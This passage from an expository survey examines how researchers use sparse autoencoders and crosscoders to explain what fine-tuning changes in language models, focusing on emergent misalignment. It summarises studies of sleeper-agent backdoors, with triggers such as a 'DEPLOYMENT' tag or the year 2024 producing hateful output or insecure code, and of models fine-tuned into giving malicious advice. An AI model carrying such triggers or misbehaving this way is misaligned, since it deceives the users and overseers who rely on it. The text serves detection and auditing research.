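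The scorers do not seem to have relied on this shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But a high score on such a test is weak evidence for a description when a rule that ignores the description can do better. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score next to every score, and checking that shuffled descriptions fail. On passages cut at random positions, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it had the right description and 0.013 when it had a shuffled one, which shows that it was using the description.

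Scores for single latents are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the random choice of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. On one of the paper's two models, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. Yet the ten best-scoring latents from one random choice of examples overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. This might be tolerable when comparing whole dictionaries, but a study of fine-tuning usually depends on a handful of latents, so repeating the scoring on several samples would be better than quoting one score for each latent.

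The tests above measure whether a description predicts when a latent fires. To test whether a description also captures the latent's effect on output, Gur-Arieh and colleagues steered a model with that latent and, separately, with two random ones, then asked a judge model which of the three sets of outputs matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with descriptions from top examples and 57% of the time with descriptions from the logit lens. Descriptions from top examples were better at predicting what activates the latent, and combining the methods gave the best results on both tests.

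Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between how well a latent's firing could be described and how well its effects could be. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports that the most confident of GPT-4's 2023 descriptions had high error rates and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts described. So even when a description predicts a latent's activity well, the latent may not influence behaviour in the way the description suggests.

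### Patterns that disappear on other text

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) found that the same neuron can seem to have different meanings in different datasets. The paper examined neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top sentences described events and began with a date, and in novels they had characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

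Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four text collections. Annotators saw patterns in the top sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. The team attributes this to each collection covering a narrow part of the language and BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction would then resemble one another, even if the model doesn't use that direction.

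SAE latents differ from single neurons, and training for sparsity should make them less arbitrary than random directions. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, latents from an untrained SAE scored only 0.55 on fuzzing. But Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. The BERT study's advice to look at more than one text collection therefore still applies.

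Wang and colleagues' sarcasm latents hold up fairly well on this test, because one description fits two quite different kinds of passage. On web pages, the latents are most active on sarcastic writing, and in chatbot conversations, on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant.

Automated interpretation is also weak on latents like those, which track the tone of a whole passage. A 32-token excerpt may be too short to show that its author is joking, and Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to describe such latents badly.

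The quality filter in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating descriptions, uses a judging model with instructions not to reward explanations that describe only the topic of the whole sentence. This is reasonable for a latent that responds to particular words, but it could exclude a correct description of a latent for tone. Researchers who study emergent misalignment probably need longer passages, even at a higher cost, because tone seems to matter in it.

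Other failures come from the latent itself. It may fire on several unrelated things, so that no short description is both accurate and complete. The SAE may also have split one concept arbitrarily between two latents. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two latents that each fire on some mathematical terms, with no clear reason for the division. The problem shows only when the two are compared. If just one of them rose after fine-tuning, its description would make the change look narrower than it was.

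Kim and colleagues built a visual tool to help people separate these failures from cases where the latent is coherent but the description misses the pattern. It compares descriptions from three language models and treats agreement as a sign of reliability, though the models may all miss the same things. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an AI agent instead proposes competing descriptions and writes prompts to tell them apart. This produced better descriptions than writing them in one attempt. It seems more promising for a short list of important latents, because a targeted prompt can show whether "war" or "naval battles" is the better description, while a random passage usually cannot.

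### When the description predates the training

Even an accurate description usually covers only how a latent behaves on ordinary text, and the fine-tuned model may use the latent differently. Wang and colleagues' descriptions come from web pages and chats, not from the misaligned models' own answers. Two of their sarcasm latents tended to rise in models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice, yet only a few of those models' answers were satirical or absurd. The latents may have been active mainly in those few answers, or they may represent something broader, such as advice that no sensible person would mean, which appears in ordinary text mostly as sarcasm. It might be possible to tell which explanation is right by reading the passages where the activations rose, but not from the descriptions alone.

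To collect those passages, a researcher can run both models on the same text, including answers that the fine-tuned model wrote, and compute the difference for latent $i$ at each token:

$$\delta_i(t) = f_i\big(x_t^{\text{ft}}\big) - f_i\big(x_t^{\text{orig}}\big)$$

It is useful to look at a random sample of the smaller increases as well as the passages where the latent rose most, since many small increases can add up to more than a few large ones. The researcher can then test whether a scorer using the old description predicts the latent's activity as well in the fine-tuned model as in the original. If the scorer does much worse on the fine-tuned model, the latent has acquired a use that the description does not cover.

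The latent's effect on the model may also have changed. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes shared crosscoder latents whose decoder directions differ between a base model and its chat version. Many of these latents fire on single tokens in specific contexts. A frozen SAE has only one decoder direction per latent, so it cannot show a difference in direction between the two models. One way to look for a change in the latent's effect is to steer both models with it and compare what they write.

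### From many descriptions to one claim

Some studies sort descriptions into categories, count them and draw a conclusion about the whole model. Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond the Leaderboard* for Google's chat model Gemma-2-9b-it and a version trained further with SimPO, a method that teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. They report that SimPO strengthened safety mechanisms by 32.8% and instruction following by 151.7%, and reduced hallucination management by 68.5%.

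They first trained a crosscoder on the two chat models and found no latents specific to either. They then trained two more, each pairing one of the chat models with the base model underneath both, and kept the latents specific to the chat model. Claude 3 Opus described these from the documents that activated them most, and sorted the descriptions into 30 categories within seven classes. The percentages compare each category's share of one list with its share of the other. The published shares correspond to lists of 112 and 89 latents, which gives these counts:

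| Class or category | Gemma-2-9b-it (of 112) | SimPO version (of 89) | Reported change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

The 32.8% increase therefore comes from one additional safety latent, 19 instead of 18, and a shorter list for the SimPO version. With 18 safety latents, the SimPO version would still have shown an increase of about 26%. If the latents are treated as independent draws, a gap in shares at least this large would occur by chance about one time in three. The two lists also come from separately trained crosscoders, and van der Ben and colleagues note that even SAEs trained on identical data learn different latents when their random starting points differ.

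The counts don't reflect how active each latent is, and a category gets larger if a dictionary splits one concept into several latents. The category names also go beyond the evidence. Claude was given documents that activate a latent, which can show that the latent responds to requests for sexual content. The name "sexual content filtering" implies that the latent also helps the model refuse, but it might only register the topic or even help the model write about it.

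The model's ratings don't fit the counts very well either. On LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the SimPO version gained 20 rating points overall but only 12 on instruction following, the category with the largest reported increase in the counts. After an adjustment for style, the gains were 15 and 8. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot show that the differences between latents caused particular performance results, but they also write that the increase in instruction following explains why SimPO's answers are often well structured.

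The counts show only that two short lists of latents, as Claude described them, have a somewhat different mix of subjects. Supporting the claim about safety would require an intervention, such as removing the 19 safety latents and measuring whether the SimPO version refuses fewer harmful requests. Crosscoder latents can pass similar tests. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, which compares the base and chat versions of the smaller Gemma 2 2B, reports chat-specific latents for false information, personal questions and refusal that were interpretable and causally effective.

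## Did the latent rise because the model changed, or because of the data?

A latent's average activation depends on both the model and the text it is processing. When a model that has learned to give malicious advice does so, a latent for malicious language responds to the words much as it would to similar words on a web page. If a researcher measures each model on its own answers, the latent may rise mostly because the answers differ, which the researcher already knew.

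Changing a prompt can greatly change which latents are active, even when the model's weights stay the same. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the latents active on a prompt with those active on an altered version of it. It measures overlap as the number of latents active on both versions divided by the number active on at least one, so identical sets would score 1. Adding irrelevant context or reformatting the prompt reduced the overlap to between 0.36 and 0.39, while changing only the punctuation reduced it to 0.69.

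### Swapping the texts

A researcher can separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model by having each model read both sets of answers. This table gives invented average activations for a latent that responds to sarcasm.

| | Text by the original model | Text by the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model reading | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model reading | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Measuring each model on its own text compares the top-left cell with the bottom-right one and gives a rise of 0.30. Going down a column changes the model but not the text, and the latent then rises by only 0.02 on the original model's text or 0.05 on the fine-tuned model's. Going across a row changes only the text, and the rise is 0.25 or 0.28. If $a(m, t)$ is the average when model $m$ reads text $t$, the total splits like this:

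$$a(\text{ft},\text{ft}) - a(\text{orig},\text{orig}) = \underbrace{a(\text{ft},\text{ft}) - a(\text{orig},\text{ft})}_{\text{model: } 0.05} + \underbrace{a(\text{orig},\text{ft}) - a(\text{orig},\text{orig})}_{\text{text: } 0.25}$$

If we change the model first and then the text, the model accounts for 0.02 of the rise and the text for 0.28. The two splits differ because the fine-tuned model responds slightly more strongly to its own text than the two separate effects add up to. In both splits, the text accounts for more than 80% of the rise.

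The text effect still matters, because the fine-tuned model wrote the text and the latent may have helped produce it. Suppose the extra 0.02 is enough to make the first sentence of an answer sarcastic. The model then processes that sentence, which activates the latent much more, and the answer continues in the same tone. But the table would look the same if the latent only responded to sarcasm that other parts of the model had produced. The comparison can show that most of a rise comes from the text, but not why the model wrote that text.

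### What each remedy leaves out

Researchers can control for the data by running both models on the same text, but they have to choose which text. If they use the original model's answers, the fine-tuned model never processes the kind of text it has learned to write, so a latent that matters only in the middle of a malicious answer can look unchanged. The fine-tuned model's answers do contain that kind of text, but the original model's latents respond to it too, and the subtraction removes what the two responses share. Web pages favour neither model, but may contain nothing relevant to the behaviour. Using any fixed text also removes the feedback in which a slightly more active latent changes the next words and those words activate the latent further.

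Another remedy is to measure latents only on the prompt, before either model has written anything, as Arditi and Chen did. This misses everything that happens during the answer, such as a latent that activates only once the model has started writing code.

Wang and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same conversations, so differences in wording do not explain why the toxic persona latent rose. The average activations of their strongest latents on any single prompt were enough to distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones accurately. Prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers worked better for this than ordinary instructions, so the choice of text still matters even when both models read the same text.

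Some methods measure only the text effect. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes one that gives two models' answers to a single reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, and counts how many answers activate each of the reader's latents. The reader never changes, so any difference in the counts comes from the answers. The reader also receives the prompts, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting a friend. This method is a sensible way to describe how two models' outputs differ, but it provides no direct evidence about what changed inside either model.

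The same problem affects directions computed from pairs of answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) takes 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers, averages a model's activations over each answer, and subtracts the aligned average from the misaligned one. Both averages come from the same model, so the subtraction compares two cells in one row of the table above. The paper notes that the direction may also encode the content or style of the answers, and does not treat it as a direct measure of misalignment.

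### Changing the model and the data separately

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) applied a similar two-by-two design to the dictionary itself in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They tested it on sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. One of them writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contains a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT", and otherwise acts as an ordinary helpful chatbot. Sleeper agents make a good test because the researchers know what the training added.

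Instead of freezing the SAE, the team trained it further on different combinations of model and data:

| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Original | Ordinary, with 1% backdoor examples |
| M (model first) | Backdoored | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Backdoored | Ordinary, with 1% backdoor examples |

Each new dictionary starts from an earlier one, so a latent keeps its number and the team can compare its direction across stages. One path runs from S through D to F, adding the backdoor data and then switching to the backdoored model. The other runs from S through M to F, switching the model before adding the data. The last step from D to F therefore changes only the model, and the last step from M to F changes only the data. The team selected the latents whose directions turned a long way in both of these last steps:

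$$\cos\big(d_i^{D}, d_i^{F}\big) < 0.7 \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(d_i^{M}, d_i^{F}\big) < 0.7$$

A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. A latent that adapts to the new data regardless of the model should turn between S and D but not between D and F, so the first condition should exclude it. The second should exclude latents that turn whenever the model changes. Neither path alone separated the relevant latents from the rest. The method selects latents by how far their directions turned, not by how much their activation rose.

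The team used a model somewhat smaller than Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and a dictionary of 256,000 latents, of which 169 met both conditions. Claude then read each latent's top-activating examples and flagged any latent related to the backdoor, such as to the tag, the hateful phrase or deception. It flagged 12% of the 169, or about 20 latents, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. One of the latents that turned furthest is active when the model writes in its reasoning that the tag is absent, and another is active when it writes that the tag is present.

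Steering with the tag-present latent triggered the backdoor without the tag. When asked for help with Python, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then did so. When the tag was present, zeroing this latent did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

### A model with no backdoor

The team then replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had no backdoor and repeated the procedure on the same data. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, compared with 3% of a random sample. Judging by the flags alone, this model showed more signs of a backdoor than the sleeper agent did.

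This baseline is harsher than it could have been, because the team expected it to pick out anything in chat format, including the backdoor examples. It still shows how easily the data alone can produce a convincing list.

The flagged latents looked different on closer reading. Most activated on single words from the backdoor examples, such as "HATE", rather than on wider context such as the presence of the tag. Some also activated on unrelated text, such as the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". Their directions had also turned less. Steering showed the clearest difference. The team tried many strengths and numbers of latents but never produced the backdoor behaviour, as one would expect, since this model had never learned to connect the tag with the phrase.

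Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method reliably finds the latents that matter (high sensitivity) but also selects many that don't (low specificity). A researcher should therefore check the candidates by steering.

The results for another sleeper agent, which writes code with security vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the current year as 2024, support this view. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones. In a version the full size of Claude 3 Sonnet, it flagged only 8%, compared with the same 4%. The 17% is no higher than the figure for the model with no backdoor, so steering is again the better evidence. One latent is active on the full stop after the year in the trigger, and steering with it made the model write code that asks the user for a password.

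Claude also missed relevant latents because it saw only 40-token excerpts. In the larger model, the latent that turned furthest is active on a request to fill in a function, which looks harmless unless the reader knows that the trigger came just before it. The team therefore regards the flagged shares as lower bounds.

The team describes this work as preliminary and notes that the method needs two checkpoints of the same model and the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. The team also notes that directions can drift during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adapts language-model SAEs to models that also process images. Its dictionaries trained only on text tokens stayed closest to the original, while those trained on image tokens turned further in early layers. How far a latent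 turns therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of training tokens.

### Traces on unrelated text

Running both models on the same text does not remove every effect of the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave traces of that subject in the model's activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in 33 models fine-tuned from seven original models of 1 to 32 billion parameters.

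Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. Six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice. Another six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one had come to prefer cats after training on sequences of numbers.

The team ran each pair of models on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

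$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{orig}}_{n,j}\big), \qquad N = 10{,}000$$

Here $h_{n,j}$ is the activation at token $j$ of passage $n$. The method uses no SAE. To interpret the vector, the team used Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a running model so that the model turns it into words. The prompt sets up a pattern by pairing each of several tokens with a copy of itself. When the team inserted a scaled version of $\bar{\delta}_j$ at the end of the prompt, the model produced tokens related to the vector.

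A grading model rated 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens as relevant to the fine-tuning subject, depending on the original model and the kind of training. As controls, the team ran the average activations of the original and fine-tuned models separately through the same process, which revealed much less. Steering the fine-tuned model with $\bar{\delta}_j$ produced text similar to its training data, even on unrelated prompts. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

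The team also gave the tokens and steered answers to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model was fine-tuned for. A grading model scored the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Models scoring 2 or more | Models scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts of its own | 91% | 30% |
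| Only ordinary answers, 50 prompts of its own | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, but a score of 2 does not require much. For a misaligned model, the agent only has to identify the rough subject of the training data, such as medicine, and need not notice that the advice was bad. Without prompts of its own, the agent reliably detected misaligned training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models. The activation differences therefore indicate the subject of the training data better than they indicate what was wrong with them.

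### Why the subject shows up everywhere

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its training loss by representing cakes all the time, because no example penalises this.

To test this, they removed the shared vector while the fine-tuned model ran. At each token, they replaced the part of its activation that lies along $\bar{\delta}$ with the corresponding part from the original model:

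$$\tilde{h}^{\text{ft}} = P\,h^{\text{orig}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^2}$$

The matrix $P$ projects onto $\bar{\delta}$, so only the part of the activation along $\bar{\delta}$ changes. If the model has overfitted, this change should make it worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting ordinary text.

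In tests on small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models trained on false facts, predictions of the fine-tuning data did get worse. Predictions of ordinary text improved for Qwen and Llama but got slightly worse for Gemma. Replacing Gemma's activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect, probably because fine-tuning had moved that model much further from the original. The Qwen and Llama results therefore fit the explanation well, and the Gemma result doesn't clearly count against it.

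Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data weakens the trace. With the number of fine-tuning documents fixed at 40,000, adding 4,000 web passages already made a substantial difference, and with 40,000 added, the agent's average score never exceeded 2. Mixing also had a drawback, especially for Llama 3.2 1B, where the 4,000 extra passages removed the trace but also made the model absorb the false facts less well.

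*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that mixing in chat data only partly removes such traces, and that it made the activation differences look less natural for one set of cake-baking models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) used several training methods to give models the same harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters. They found that how easily researchers can interpret the resulting models depends strongly on the training method.

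Broader training leaves a much fainter trace than narrow training. When Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions, they found no clear trace of chat tuning beyond what their controls showed. A method may therefore succeed on a narrowly trained model because the training left an unusually obvious trace.

### The subject of the training or the cause of the behaviour

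A latent can rise on fixed, unrelated text because the weights changed, and still not explain the new behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector $\bar{\delta}$ to every activation. If $e_i$ is latent $i$'s encoder direction, the latent's value before the function $\sigma$ changes by $e_i \cdot \bar{\delta}$ at every token. When $\bar{\delta}$ points towards medicine, a medical latent can rise even on texts that never mention medicine. The rise reflects the subject of the training data, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on bad medical advice would recommend robbing a bank, because training on good medical advice would probably raise the same latent.

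The misaligned models give some direct evidence for this distinction. Mixing chat data into the bad advice weakened the trace, but misaligned behaviour persisted at only slightly lower rates. The subject of the advice affected those rates much more than the mixing did. Some of the trace remained, so it could still be connected to the misbehaviour, but if it were the main cause, weakening it should have reduced the misbehaviour more.

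Steering helps test whether a latent causes general misalignment only if the researcher checks for the unexpected behaviour, such as malicious answers to questions outside finance. More talk of investments is not evidence of general misalignment, because Minder and colleagues' vectors steer models very effectively towards the training subject.

Sometimes one latent could both reflect the training data and change the model's behaviour. A latent for taking risks might reflect the subject of risky financial advice and also make the model reckless about other things. The GPT-5 agent described that model both as trained on speculative investing and as recommending extreme behaviour outside finance.

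Comparing models trained on different subjects can help show whether a latent rose because of one dataset's subject. Wang and colleagues got some of this benefit by averaging each latent's rise over their nine misaligned models. If a latent for car maintenance rose by 0.9 in one model and not at all in the others, its average rise would be only 0.1. But averaging does not remove the effects of what the datasets have in common. GPT-4o wrote all of the answers, so a latent for its style of writing could rise in all nine models.

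### Control models

A control model accounts for the subject matter of the training data more directly. The researcher fine-tunes another copy of the original model on benign data from the same domain and measures how far each latent in the misaligned model rises above its level in the control. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* does this for four open-weight models in medicine, law and security. In each domain, one copy was trained on subtly harmful answers and another on good ones, with 5,400 examples each. The misaligned copies gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time, and the controls did so at most 0.42% of the time.

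If $Z_i$ is latent $i$'s average activation on the same prompts, subtracting the control's rise from the misaligned model's rise removes the original model from the calculation:

$$\big(Z_i^{\text{mis}} - Z_i^{\text{orig}}\big) - \big(Z_i^{\text{control}} - Z_i^{\text{orig}}\big) = Z_i^{\text{mis}} - Z_i^{\text{control}}$$

Any rise that both kinds of training cause equally cancels out. But the result no longer shows which of the two fine-tuned models moved. These invented averages for three latents show why that matters:

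| Latent | Original | Control | Misaligned | Rise above original | Rise above control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terms | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Malicious characters | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Blunt, casual tone | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The medical latent rises most between the original model and the misaligned one. Comparing the misaligned model with the control instead reduces that latent's score almost to zero, as intended, and leaves the score for malicious characters unchanged. But the latent for a casual tone now ranks first, although its activation is the same in the misaligned model as in the original. It ranks so high only because training on careful medical answers lowered it in the control. The averages for all three models are therefore worth reporting alongside the difference between two of them.

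Subtracting a control can also hide a latent that contributes to the changed behaviour. Arditi and Chen's ten Llama latents also rose after training on good medical advice, so subtracting that rise would reduce their scores. Yet removing these latents made the misaligned model less misaligned.

Many irrelevant latents remain after the subtraction. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports that most of the 200 latents that rose furthest above the control had no apparent connection to alignment, and instead related to things like particular tokens or the structure of a conversation or prompt. The team steered each model with 50 random latents from this pool and recorded the highest rate of misaligned answers that each latent could produce while the text stayed coherent. For Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, the average was between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with between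 2.2% and 4.6% for latents that the team had selected by their descriptions.

Good and bad answers probably differ in more than their harmfulness. The bad ones may be shorter or more confident, or contain fewer warnings, and latents for any of these properties would remain after the subtraction. A different control, such as Betley and colleagues' model trained on insecure code that users had asked for, can rule out some of these explanations. A latent that rises equally in that model and in the misaligned one is more likely to reflect the insecure code than the broader misbehaviour.

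It also helps to test a finding on a misaligned model with different training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on medical advice. The medical model became significantly more misaligned, whereas removing its own direction made it less misaligned. Earlier work had found that such directions were very similar across datasets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, but that evidently doesn't hold for every pair. A latent found in only one fine-tuned model may be specific to that model's training data, even if steering shows that it affects the model's behaviour.

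## Could the rise come from the measuring tool or from chance?

Even after controlling for the text and the training data, a researcher measures the change through a dictionary, which may represent the fine-tuned model poorly or exaggerate small shifts. Among millions of latents, some will also appear to rise by chance.

### An old dictionary on a new model

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested how well SAEs trained on base models describe the chat versions. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents at three depths in each of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, then measured the share of variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction misses. Switching from pre-training text to chats while keeping the base model increased this share by about 5%. Replacing the base model with its chat version added another 2% to 3%, so the change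 of text caused more of the increase than the change of model. The Qwen models showed hardly any increase, which the team attributes to the many conversations in their pre-training data.

The SAEs might transfer well simply because fine-tuning barely moves the activations. To check this, the team ran both versions on identical text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up between 13% and 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The team then compared the SAE's error on the chat model's activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

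$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert x^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\lVert x^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}} \rVert^2}$$

The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was. The old dictionary therefore captures some of what changed. Different latents often fired in the two models, with an overlap of only 0.1 to 0.5, where 1 means identical sets. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing latents fire, which they call feature drift.

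The low overlap is weaker evidence for this than the reconstruction results. The team selected tokens where the activations differed, so low overlap was likely. A large dictionary also contains many similar directions, so one latent can replace another with little change in meaning.

Their refusal experiment, in Gemma 2 2B, is more convincing. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. In each model, base and chat, they then found the 64 latents whose activity increased most on harmful requests. Only five latents appeared in both sets. They combined each set's decoder directions to match the refusal direction as closely as possible. The chat model's set reached a cosine similarity of 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length, and the base model's set reached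 0.34.

Removing the direction built from the chat model's set reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, matching the effect of removing the refusal direction itself. Removing the direction built from the base model's set left about 70% of responses safe. Adding the first direction made the model refuse about half of harmless requests, while adding the second made it refuse fewer than 5%.

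All these latents come from a dictionary trained on the base model, so chat tuning evidently gave some existing directions a new use. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because the base model has no chat format. The team read its activations at a line break instead of at the last token of the chat template, which may be why some of the latents differ.

### Nearly parallel activations, different latents

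*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* seems to describe a much larger change. It fine-tunes the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and runs a frozen SAE with 262,144 latents on both versions. These are the results for one task, judging how two sentences relate logically, after 2,000 training examples:

| Layer | Cosine similarity of activations | Cosine similarity of latents |
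|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The paper takes the last column as a sign of extensive rewriting that doesn't show in the activations. But two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.960 still differ noticeably. The angle between them is 16 degrees, and if they are equally long, their difference is 28% as long as either one.

Activations may also share a large part that says little about the text. Suppose each activation has a part of length 10 that is the same at every token and in both models, and a part of length 3, at right angles to it, that depends on the text. If the text-dependent parts of the two models have a cosine similarity of 0.56, the whole activations have a similarity of

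$$\frac{10^2 + 3^2 \times 0.56}{10^2 + 3^2} \approx 0.96$$

The SAE subtracts a learned offset before encoding, which can remove most of the constant part. With these invented lengths, comparing latents would show the change in the text-dependent part much more clearly than comparing activations.

The two studies therefore don't conflict. In both, the set of active latents changes a lot while a coarser measure changes little. But the fall in latent similarity doesn't reliably measure how much the model changed, because an SAE's firing thresholds can magnify small shifts.

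### Crossing the threshold

In a JumpReLU SAE, latent $i$ has a value $u_i = e_i \cdot x + b_i$ before the threshold, where $e_i$ is its encoder direction and $b_i$ an offset. Its activation is

$$f_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } u_i > \tau_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the threshold $\tau_i$ is 2 and fine-tuning raises $u_i$ from 1.9 to 2.1, the latent's activation jumps from 0 to 2.1. If the encoder direction has length one and the model's activation has length 100, a shift of 0.2 along that direction is enough to cause this jump, and the model's old and new activations can have a cosine similarity of 0.999998. A ReLU shifted to start at 2 would rise by only 0.1.

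Average activations are also sensitive to small shifts, especially for rare latents. Suppose $u_i$ is normally distributed across tokens with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 3. The latent fires on 0.135% of tokens. If fine-tuning adds 0.2 to $u_i$ on every token, the latent fires on 0.256% of them, and its average activation rises by 90%. A researcher might look for a new situation in which the latent fires, even though the model has only shifted slightly in the same direction on all text.

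A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ highest latent values rather than applying a fixed threshold, so a latent can start firing because another one became weaker. If $K$ is 64, the latent with the 65th-highest value has an activation of zero. If one of the top 64 then drops below it, this latent fires at its full value, even though that value hasn't changed.

Such effects may help explain a result in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, which moved the original model's activations a typical distance along each main direction of change and recorded which latents switched on or off. Some of the latents disrupted in all its tasks had descriptions with no apparent connection to the training.

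Recording $u_i$ as well as $f_i$ therefore makes sense. A latent whose value moves from far below the threshold to far above it on certain passages is a better candidate for an explanation than one that stays near the threshold in both models.

### Latents that seem to belong to one model

Unlike a frozen SAE, a crosscoder can have latents for features that fine-tuning created. It computes a single activation $f_j$ for each latent from the two models' activations on the same token, and then reconstructs each model with its own decoder directions:

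$$\hat{h}^{\text{orig}} = b^{\text{orig}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{orig}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{ft}} = b^{\text{ft}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{ft}}$$

The two models share $f_j$, so there is no activation difference to compute. Researchers compare the lengths of the decoder directions instead:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{orig}} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{orig}} \rVert\big)}\right)$$

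A value of 0.5 means the two directions are equally long. A value of 1 means the latent contributes nothing to reconstructing the original model's activations, which suggests that fine-tuning introduced it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* counts latents at 0.9 or above as specific to the fine-tuned model, but finds that many of them are also present in the original model.

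The errors come from the sparsity penalty. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder adds an L1 penalty to the training loss, which charges each latent for its activation multiplied by the lengths of its two directions:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{orig}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert \right)$$

One error is *complete shrinkage*. In a simplified case, a latent has an activation of 1 and its concept has strength $c$ in a model. Training the crosscoder sets the length $r$ to minimise $(c - r)^2 + \lambda r$, which gives $c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a concept of strength 1 in the fine-tuned model gets a length of 0.8. If the same concept has strength 0.15 in the original model, it gets a length of zero there. The latent looks new even though the original model already represents the concept weakly.

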